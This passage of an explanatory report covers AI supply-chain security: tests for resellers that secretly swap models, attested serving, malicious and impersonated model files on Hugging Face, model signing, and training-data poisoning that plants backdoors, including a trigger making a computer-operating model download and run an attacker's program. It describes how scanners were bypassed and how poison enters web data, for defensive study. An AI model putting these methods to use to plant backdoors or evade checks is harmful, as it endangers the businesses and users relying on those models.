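A reseller that swaps only some requests is harder to catch. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, worked out how many requests a tester needs. Their method, IRIS, asks the endpoint for something random, such as a string of 16 coin flips. Language models are bad at randomness, and each is bad in its own way. IRIS learns what the genuine model's strings look like and treats a sufficiently untypical one as a *tell*. The number of requests is

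m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

Here m is the number of requests, and the tester accepts a probability δ of missing the swap. The reseller sends a fraction ε of requests to the substitute, and q is the probability that an answer from the substitute is a tell.

Each request produces a tell with probability at least εq, so the chance that m requests produce none is at most (1 − εq)^m, which is no more than e^(−εqm). Setting e^(−εqm) equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

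Zhang, Zhang and Qin applied it to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a 4-bit copy substituted for the 16-bit original. With the coin-flip question, q was 0.42. If the reseller uses the compressed copy for a tenth of requests and the tester accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitution, then m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) = 3.00 / 0.042, or about 72 requests.

When they asked for a number from a range of 100 instead, q was only 0.06. The formula now gives about 500 requests, but that is far too few because the genuine model also produces tells, at a rate of around 5% in this experiment. In 500 requests, an endpoint that always serves the genuine model would produce about 25 tells. One that substitutes another model for 10% of requests would produce 22.5 from its 450 genuine answers and 3 from its 50 substituted ones, or 25.5 in all. Chance alone moves such a count up or down by about five, so a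 difference of half a tell is too small to detect. To distinguish a rate of 5.1% from one of 5% with a 5% risk of error either way, the tester would need more than 500,000 requests.

The floor, the rate at which the genuine model produces tells, matters even when q is 0.42. Seventy-two requests are enough to make a tell from the substitute likely, but an honest endpoint with a 5% floor would also produce three or four. To accuse the reseller on the basis of one tell, a tester needs a stricter threshold, at which the genuine model produces a tell in fewer than one answer in 1,400. Otherwise the tester has to compare tell rates, 8.7% against 5%, which takes about 500 requests.

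Larger models were easier to check. On Qwen3-4B, every coin-flip answer from the compressed copy revealed the substitution, which lowers the formula's result to 30. But requests for random bits are conspicuous, so a dishonest reseller could learn to recognise them and send them to the real model.

### Tests that allow for honest differences

API-TAIL, KBF and AgentProv all try to ignore a reseller's settings and react only to a different model.

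API-TAIL runs the claimed model's weights and scores each returned answer by how unlikely that model was to produce it. Changing the settings tends to shift the scores of the whole batch, while a substitute model adds individual answers that still score high after that shift is accounted for. The method therefore finds the single temperature that best explains the batch, then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the claimed model's expected score. To set a limit for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and took the highest threshold that any of them required. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

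KBF tests a suspect model with obscure questions that have numerical answers. It keeps only the questions to which the genuine model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong, because a repeated mistake is a good way to identify a model. It then counts how often the suspect model's answers differ. When the researchers asked the genuine Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions again, 1.3% of its answers differed from the recorded ones. On one reseller's platform, 43.8% of the answers from the model advertised as Sonnet differed.

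AgentProv offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. A model's choices are stable, and a short system prompt rarely changes them. This method suits a support desk that issues refunds, where the model's actions matter more than its wording.

| Test | Swaps it caught | False alarms on honest endpoints | What it can miss |
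|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | A 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests | At most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 ordinary endpoints | One deployment of the model's previous release, caught at most 7% of the time on long answers |
| KBF | 155 of 155 complete swaps to a model of similar or lower price | 0 of 16 | Small partial swaps; 95% detection needs 15–34% of requests to go to a budget model, or 22–55% to a similar one |
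| AgentProv | 630 of 630 complete swaps | 1 of 15 with added system prompts | Swaps of half the requests |

These figures come from each team's own experiments, so the rows are not directly comparable. KBF's zero comes from only 16 clean trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 17%. Fang and colleagues report 28 more clean trials on newer models and 30 under varied prompts and temperatures, which makes a rate that high unlikely. Under those varied settings, the test from Gao and colleagues raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials, and IRIS did so in 6 of 30.

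API-TAIL is the best of the three at finding small partial swaps. It works on ordinary messages, so the retailer could use its customers' own questions, which the reseller couldn't recognise as a test. But it needs the model's weights, so the retailer couldn't use it to check Claude or GPT. Checking Kimi K3.1 Pro would require renting a very large machine, because the model is larger than those Mei and colleagues tested, which had about 30 billion parameters. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, API-TAIL also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt.

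KBF and AgentProv need only a trusted endpoint to compare with. The retailer could therefore check a reseller's Kimi against Moonshot's own service, though Moonshot can change what runs there too. A KBF audit costs about 67 cents even for GPT-6 Astra, once somebody has prepared the questions. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter with OpenAI's own endpoints, and all nine matched.

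A reseller that forwards requests to the advertised model can still read the customers' names and addresses in them, or alter the reply before passing it on. If the reply contains an instruction for the retailer's software to refund £20, a malicious intermediary could change the amount or the account, and a test of the model's identity might find nothing wrong. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported malicious intermediaries in the market, according to Fang and colleagues, and covered 428 cheap routing services, according to Zhang, Zhang and Qin.

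### Attested serving

*Attested serving* gives customers a signed record of what the server loaded, so they don't have to guess the model from its answers. It depends on a *trusted execution environment*, an area of a processor that encrypts its memory and locks out even the machine's owner. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software being loaded, and that software can then check or hash the weights. The hardware signs the result with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.

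The retailer's software verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the weights Moonshot published, so even a very good compressed copy would fail the check. The retailer must also send its messages over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. Otherwise the reseller could show the retailer an attestation from one server and answer from another. The connection also keeps the reseller from reading or altering messages on the way.

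The retailer then relies less on the reseller and more on other people. It has to trust the makers of the processor and the AI chip, because anyone who obtained their signing keys could forge an attestation. It also has to trust whoever wrote and reviewed the serving software, because a hash only identifies the program, which could load the right weights and still add a hidden prompt or copy messages elsewhere. It still has to trust whoever holds the machine, either the reseller or its cloud provider, because researchers have defeated such protections on machines they could open. These checks don't cover how Moonshot trained the weights, which would require attested training.

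Closed models are also harder to verify because customers have no published hash to compare against. A shadow API that forwards requests to OpenAI could attest to its own forwarding software, but only OpenAI could attest to the model.

Mathematical proofs of correct computation would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they take too long to produce for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware more promising because it slows the model down less, though it works only if providers adopt it.

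Microsoft's Azure has rented out protected machines with NVIDIA's H100 chips since 2024, and by 2025 small companies such as Tinfoil and Phala were selling access to open-weight models with attestations. A business can buy attested serving in 2026, but it has to find a seller that attests the particular model it wants. Its software must also check the attestation on every new connection and refuse to send customers' messages if the check fails.

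## Malicious and impersonated model files on Hugging Face, and what signing proves

If the retailer runs a model on its own machines, no reseller can swap it for a cheaper one. But the retailer first has to download the files, usually from Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and publish a model. A malicious upload can attack the retailer's computers while the model is loading, even if it doesn't affect the model's answers.

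### Why loading a model can run a program

After training a model, developers have to save it in a form that other programs can read. Many use *pickle*, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python carries out each instruction as it reads the file.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the instructions that make this dangerous. One imports a Python function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. A legitimate model file might use them to call a function that reads weights into a table. A malicious file can use them to pass the operating system a command that connects the computer to the attacker's. The command runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the model, which on the retailer's server might include access to the order database.

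Hugging Face released the *safetensors* format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short header that describes them. It has no instructions for calling functions, so a program can read it without running anything the publisher wrote. Independent auditors have reviewed the format's security. GGUF, a format from 2023 that is popular for compressed models, also stores weights as plain data.

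Safetensors protects the computer that loads a model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model itself is safe. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* points out that an attacker who can write to a company's storage could still replace the weights with ones that behave differently. The new file would load safely, but the model might then approve the wrong refunds, perhaps only when a message triggered a backdoor.

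A safe weights file can come with an unsafe script. Some models need custom code to load, which the publisher ships with the weights and the user must agree to run. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied this practice on five model-sharing platforms. A retailer that accepts only safetensors should also refuse such code, or have a programmer read it before running it.

### How common pickle still is

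Kellas and colleagues examined the file formats in Hugging Face *repositories*, the folders where publishers keep a model's files. They counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these contained a pickle file. About 21% of models were available only as pickle files. These included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

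Users downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but that number exaggerates the danger because many of those users may have loaded only the safetensors copy. These figures are more than a year and a half old, and pickle's share may have fallen since.

A *restricted loader*, one of the two main defences against a malicious pickle file, lets the file call only functions on a short approved list. PyTorch, the main software for building models, has had one switched on by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% had at least one model this loader would block. Some software library maintainers turn it off so their users' models keep working. The team's tool, PickleBall, creates a separate approved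 list for each library from its source code. In tests it blocked all 84 malicious models, but it also failed to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

Hugging Face checks uploads with a *scanner*, which searches each file for functions known to be dangerous. A scanner can miss a dangerous function that isn't on its list, and it can fail to process a file that Python will still run. *Sign Your Weights* counts seven ways around Hugging Face's scanner that two security companies disclosed through 2025. Passing a scan is therefore only weak evidence that a file is safe. Scanners also flag some harmless files.

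Many developers use flagged models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of them in more than 5,000 projects. One, a small model that classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects.

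A flagged file could do something unsafe, but its publisher may have meant no harm, so the numbers measure exposure rather than attacks. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and found none that verified where the model came from. Their method would have missed checks that a company makes elsewhere, such as when it copies a model to its internal storage.

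### The nullifAI files, February 2025

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not marked as unsafe, using a technique the company called nullifAI. Each pickle file began with instructions to connect the victim's computer to the attacker's, and the rest of the file was broken. The scanner checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped at the error without flagging the file. Python runs the instructions in a pickle file as it reads them, so it would have run the malicious ones before reaching the error.

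These files were unlikely to harm many businesses. One repository was named "glockr1/ballr7", and unusual compression kept PyTorch's standard loading command from opening either model. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of the technique than a real campaign, and it named no victims. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed its scanner to find threats in broken files.

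### The fake OpenAI model, May 2026

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a much more convincing fake. Somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, almost word for word, to a repository under the publisher name Open-OSS. The copy added an instruction to download the repository and run a start file. On a Windows computer, the start file fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched the program was named as if it verified checksums. The attacker didn't need a pickle file, because users ran the start file themselves.

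The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company HiddenLayer called these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. These names are strong evidence that the likes were fake, but only indirect evidence about the downloads. HiddenLayer did not estimate how many downloads were genuine.

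TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* nevertheless reported that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers. The true number of infections is unknown but probably far smaller, because even a genuine download did no harm unless the user ran the file on Windows.

Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories that another account had uploaded on April 24, with nearly identical code. Several had names resembling those of popular models, such as "DeepSeek-V4-Pro". HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and access key stored on it. Malicious uploads are a practical risk, although nobody has published a reliable count of victims.

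### Abandoned publisher names, September 2025

Unlike a fake publisher, who has to attract new users, an attacker who takes over an old publisher's name can reach people who already use that publisher's models. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed how this could happen on Hugging Face. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Suppose a small company called ShopHelp publishes a model as "ShopHelp/returns", and the retailer's software downloads it by that name. If ShopHelp deletes its account, the download fails. But anyone can then register the name ShopHelp and upload a malicious model called "returns". The retailer's software would start working again, but it would download the malicious model.

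The retailer is less likely to notice if ShopHelp first transfers its models to another company. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the retailer's software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If ShopHelp then deletes its old account and an attacker registers the name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and the retailer's software would download it without interruption.

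Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services with catalogues from which customers can deploy Hugging Face models. Each catalogue contained several models whose publishers no longer existed. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed the models, the code gave them access to the machines the models ran on. On Vertex AI this was an isolated environment with limited reach, but on Azure they gained the endpoint's permissions, which they describe as a way into the customer's wider cloud account.

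They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them. In September 2025 they wrote that the general risk remained. The risk is practical because the weakness existed in services that businesses use, but the only takeovers they describe are ones they carried out themselves.

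### How model signing works

In all of these cases, the user relied on a name or description on a web page. A signature ties the files themselves to whoever approved them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for signing models. The format's designers work at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA.

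Suppose ShopHelp publishes its model as three files. Its signing program computes a hash of each file and lists the file names and hashes in a *manifest*. The program then signs the manifest with ShopHelp's private key, a number that only ShopHelp should have, and saves the result in a separate signature file, leaving the model files unchanged.

The retailer downloads everything and runs a checking program. With ShopHelp's public key, which anyone may have, the program confirms that ShopHelp signed this manifest. It then hashes the files on the retailer's disk and compares the results with the manifest. In this invented example, someone has altered the weights on the way (real hashes of this kind have 64 characters):

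| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the retailer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7d19… | 7d19… |
| tokenizer.json | e04b… | e04b… |
| model.safetensors | 52ac… | b8f3… |

The last pair doesn't match, so the check fails and the retailer shouldn't load the model. Changing a single weight out of billions would produce a different hash. The retailer can't tell from the hashes what changed or why, and a faulty download would also cause a mismatch.

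The attacker could try to hide the change by putting the changed file's hash, b8f3…, in the manifest. The hashes would then match, but ShopHelp's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also replace ShopHelp's signature with a valid one made using their own key. A checking program must therefore confirm both that the signature is valid and that the signer is ShopHelp.

Checking the signature only works if the retailer knows ShopHelp's real key or identity. It should get that information from ShopHelp's own website or a contract, since an attacker who controlled the model's page could post a different key there. Similarly, if ShopHelp publishes plain hashes only on the page with the files, anyone who can replace the files can probably replace the hashes too.

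With Sigstore, a free signing service, a publisher can sign a model by logging in to an account, without having to guard a private key for years. The customer then checks that the signature came from that account. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. A publisher that watches the log can spot a signature that someone else made in its name.

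CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. Somebody could alter the files on the retailer's disk in between. Verifying a large model takes time. Hashing the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 at two gigabytes a second would take about 12 minutes. To save time, CoSAI suggests hashing several files, or several parts of a large file, at once.

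### What these checks would have stopped

On Hugging Face, a user can pin a model by giving its commit, a long identifier that Hugging Face computes from the files' contents. An attacker can't upload different files under the same commit. The table compares pinning with the other two checks.

| Incident | Pinning an exact version | Checking a hash | Checking a signature and its signer |
|---|---|---|---|
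| nullifAI files | No help | No help | Helps a company that accepts only publishers it has approved |
| Fake OpenAI model | No help | Helps if the hashes come from OpenAI and cover every file | Helps if OpenAI signed the real model |
| Re-registered names | Helps anyone who pinned the genuine model | Helps anyone who recorded the genuine hash | Helps if the original publisher signed |

The nullifAI files were malicious from the start, so pinning them would have kept the malicious version, and their hashes would have matched the ones on their own page. Requiring signatures would have kept them out only if the company also had a list of acceptable signers, because the attacker could have signed the files. Banning pickle files would have been a simpler way to block them.

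That rule would not have stopped the fake OpenAI model, whose malware was in a script. Comparing the files with OpenAI's hashes before running them would have revealed the extra script. But a user careful enough to look up the hashes would probably have found OpenAI's real page. The people most at risk were those who trusted the trending list, and a check helps them only if their employer's systems run it automatically.

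Pinning a download to a specific commit works best against an attacker who takes over an abandoned name. Software that requests the original commit by its full hash will either receive the original files or fail with an error. A label such as "main" or "v1" isn't enough, because an attacker could give a malicious version the same label. A business that deploys a model from a cloud catalogue may be unable to choose which version the cloud company fetches, so the cloud company has to do the pinning.

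All three checks work only if the business identified the right publisher at the start. If the retailer first downloads "ShopHelp/returns" after the attacker has taken the name, pinning will keep the retailer on the attacker's model.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its example of a signed model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers verify the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it proves that they have the copy NVIDIA published, but not that Meta produced those weights. Customers following NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from NVIDIA's own servers. An attacker who had taken over those servers could replace both the certificate and the model, so a cautious customer would save the certificate once and keep using that copy.

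IBM signs its Granite language models. For version 5.0 and later, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* lists three certificate fingerprints that a successful check should show. For earlier versions, the customer confirms that the signature came from a particular IBM email account. IBM still calls signing experimental and warns that it may change. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reported IBM's claim that the Granite 4.0 models were the first to be signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. NVIDIA was already signing models by then, so the claim can be true only of the combination of signing and certification.

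Red Hat, a software company that IBM owns, distributes a Granite model in a signed package and publishes the command for verifying it. OpenSSF and Google have built a prototype that automatically signs a model when its author uploads it to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models.

Automatic signing would spare publishers the work, but it may prove less. If the site signs whatever an account uploads, a thief with the account's password can get a valid signature for a malicious file. Signing during training, with credentials the upload account doesn't have, gives better protection.

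Platforms' rules may matter more than signing tools in getting publishers to sign. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared signing on Hugging Face with signing on three sites for ordinary software. It found that requiring signatures increased their use, while dedicated tools improved their quality. If the same holds for models, a signing requirement on Hugging Face would lead more publishers to sign.

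### Compressed copies of signed models

Even when a developer signs its weights, many users run a different file. A firm that can't afford a large server often looks for a compressed copy. Someone other than the developer usually made that copy, and its hash differs from the original's, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

Whoever compressed the model could sign the result, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature proves only who made the compressed file. A dishonest person could compress the developer's weights, add a backdoor and sign the file. To rule this out, the retailer would have to compress the original weights itself and get exactly the same file.

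Liu and Tsai tested how often a user could do this. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained usable model files. None recorded all the details their procedure required. For 148 of them, the original weights and any extra data used in the compression were available in principle, and only a record of the software and settings was missing. The GGUF format has no field for most of those settings, so this result reflects the format more than the publishers' honesty.

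The missing settings matter because of rounding. The software compresses weights in small blocks and searches for the scale that preserves each block best. The search repeats calculations of the form *a* × *b* + *c*. Some programs round the product before adding *c*, while others round only the final result. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the software picks, and therefore the stored numbers. Two honest people can therefore compress the same weights and get files with different hashes.

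The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai took four models whose publisher had disclosed more than most and tried to reproduce two compressed files for each. Using only the information on the models' pages, they reproduced one of the eight files. After they added the rounding setting and the publisher's exact choice of format for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on a standard Intel-type processor. Making every computer round the same way worsened one model's predictions by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

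Until publishers record these details, a retailer that needs a compressed model can download the developer's signed weights and compress them itself. It could also choose a model its developer has already compressed, as Moonshot has done with Kimi K3.

### An authentic file from a dishonest publisher

The retailer can check that a file is the one ShopHelp signed, but this doesn't show whether ShopHelp is honest or competent. CoSAI's paper distinguishes between the kinds of claims a publisher can sign. An integrity claim states that a model has a certain hash. A provenance claim states how the publisher made the model and from what data. A property claim might give the model's score on a test.

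The retailer can confirm an integrity claim by hashing the files, but it can't confirm other kinds of claim that way. Moonshot, for instance, could sign a statement that it removed hacking data before training Kimi K3.1 Pro. The signature would prove that Moonshot made the statement and that nobody had edited it since, but the statement could still be false. CoSAI answers that customers who discover a false claim can stop trusting whoever signed it. That gives a large company a reason to be truthful, but it does little to deter someone who can open a new account.

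CoSAI also writes that signing means the risk of a hub altering a model is "completely eliminated", but this is true only for customers who check the signature. If OpenAI had signed the real Privacy Filter, that would not have protected people who downloaded the fake one without checking for a signature.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, which makes tampering by an insider harder because a change between the two would show up. Tampering before the first signature would still go undetected. In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds installed updates in which attackers had hidden malware before the company signed them.

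### Checks before a model enters company systems

A business can enforce these checks by routing all downloads through a single point. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that examines each model, then allows, blocks or quarantines it. The paper reports no test results, but the steps are practical.

In one example, a team wants to use an unsigned model from a public site, and the model's file format can run code during loading. The gate scans the files, quarantines them and records what is missing. The team can then ask the publisher for a signature or convert the model to a safe format. If the company has an isolated test machine, it can also load the model there and watch for unexpected programs or network connections, either of which would be a reason to block the model.

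One employee could run such a gate for the retailer. The employee would follow the link to Hugging Face from the developer's website, since searching Hugging Face might lead to a fake. They would download an exact commit, reject pickle files and unreviewed scripts, and verify the signature if there is one. If there isn't, they could at least compare the hashes with any that the developer has published elsewhere. Then they would record the hashes and copy the files to the retailer's own storage, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend for sensitive systems. A later takeover of the publisher's name would not affect this copy.

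The retailer must then protect its own copy. *Sign Your Weights* warns that many companies let every data scientist and several automated systems write to the storage that holds their models, so one stolen password could let an attacker replace the weights. The retailer should let only the gate write to its model storage. The support desk's server should load models only from there, and should check their hashes against the recorded ones each time it starts.

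Tan and colleagues also recommend giving the server as few permissions as possible. A support model needs access to the order and refund systems to do its job, but it rarely needs to contact arbitrary internet addresses. Blocking those connections would have stopped the nullifAI files from connecting to the attacker's computer, even if they had passed every earlier check.

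## How 250 documents can poison a model's training data

A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor that a stranger planted through the training data, much of which comes from the public web. An experiment from October 2025 suggests that the size of this data protects a model much less than researchers had assumed. They had expected it to help because one person's pages would make up almost none of the total.

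### The experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch and put a known amount of poison in each model's training data. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount for their size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

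Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. An attacker would gain little from this, though Anthropic suggests that someone could put the trigger on a website to disable any model that reads the page. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. To test for something like insecure code, they would first have had to train the models further.

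The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is, token by token. It is low for fluent prose and high for random words. They had each model continue 300 clean passages, once with the trigger at the end and once without it, and compared the results. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the average increase was above 200 at every model size, and the models still produced normal text without the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in both.

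The team found the same pattern with two other behaviours. In one test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a finished chat model from Meta, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. That attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The fine-tuning result matters to a retailer that wants to train its support model on old customer conversations, because strangers wrote half of that text. But a dishonest shopper would have less power than the researchers, because the shopper writes only the questions, while the researchers also wrote the answers.

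### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. For the largest model, 250 of them come to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016% of the training data.

Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. The table shows how much the two assumptions differ. The last row is hypothetical because nobody has run this experiment on so much data.

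| Training data | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | About 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their percentage of the training data, attacks get easier as developers collect more data. The attacker still needs only 250 documents, and a developer that collects more of the web is more likely to pick them up. Attacks would get harder if the percentage mattered, because few people could write six million documents without anyone noticing.

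Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text they are trained on. A rare trigger probably also helps the attacker. It appears almost nowhere in the clean text, so training on that text does little to undo the effect of the poisoned documents.

The finding may not extend to the models businesses use. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

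### How a stranger's text gets into the data

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents in the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get a developer to collect them, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to do this. The first works on image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the pictures. If a domain name on the list expires, whoever buys it can choose which pictures later users receive from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. They bought several domains and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

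The second way works on Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which at the time copied the English articles twice a month in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon removed it. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did not block the accounts making them.

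They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack, and found none. Six of the datasets then added hashes so that a downloader could reject any picture that had changed. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, so this check also rejects harmless images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

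Hashes don't solve the problem for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. There is no trusted original to compare a page with, and if an attacker wrote the page, a hash would only confirm that the developer received it unchanged.

An attacker doesn't need to own a website to get into Common Crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment on somebody else's page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 archived pages. They replaced some of these with their own text in a simulation, and the software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the replacements. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3, the data behind Ai2's OLMo models. The overall chance is

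0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data at that rate. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need to try about 6,300, which a program that posts spam could easily do.

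The true number is probably higher. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam blockers. Their comments also averaged about 38 words, far shorter than the documents in the 2025 experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments are enough to plant a backdoor.

### What filters catch

Developers filter web text mainly to improve its quality. The Dolma 3 filters remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, not in English or badly written. They evaluate each page as a whole, so a well-written article can get a poisoned comment below it through the filters. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with the researchers' comments, compared with 7.2% of the same pages with their original comments.

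Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. An ordinary data pipeline might therefore block the 2025 attack but let through well-written false claims.

Graf and colleagues suggest improving filters by removing comments before training, or by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. But a filter would have to catch nearly all of an attacker's documents to let fewer than 250 through, and it would also remove useful text.

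### What survives later training

After the general training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, usually with data they choose more carefully. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives this later training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch languages.

Graf and colleagues tested comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison that made up 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean instruction training then removed most of the effect, lowering the figure to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. The larger models lost more of the effect than the smaller ones.

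*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with a much more dangerous behaviour. The backdoor caused a model that operates a computer to issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then put the models through three stages of clean training.

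One version of the trigger was a kind of file path that could easily appear in a user's request. The researchers gave each finished model 32 attempts at every test prompt. The largest model issued the command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts, and the smallest on 13.1%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on standard tests.

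The two studies' results may differ because the teams planted different behaviors. Clean examples can correct a general preference for Citroën because it affects ordinary answers, but a command that appears only after a trigger is harder to correct because clean examples rarely contain the trigger. Neither team tested this explanation.

Hu and colleagues also used far more than 250 documents, about 500,000 at their 0.1% rate. When they cut this to 2,500, using a rarer trigger and only one training run, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts at each, compared with 20.0% for the same trigger with the full amount of poison. Harmful behaviour that survives later training therefore seems to need much more poison than gibberish does, at least in models this small.

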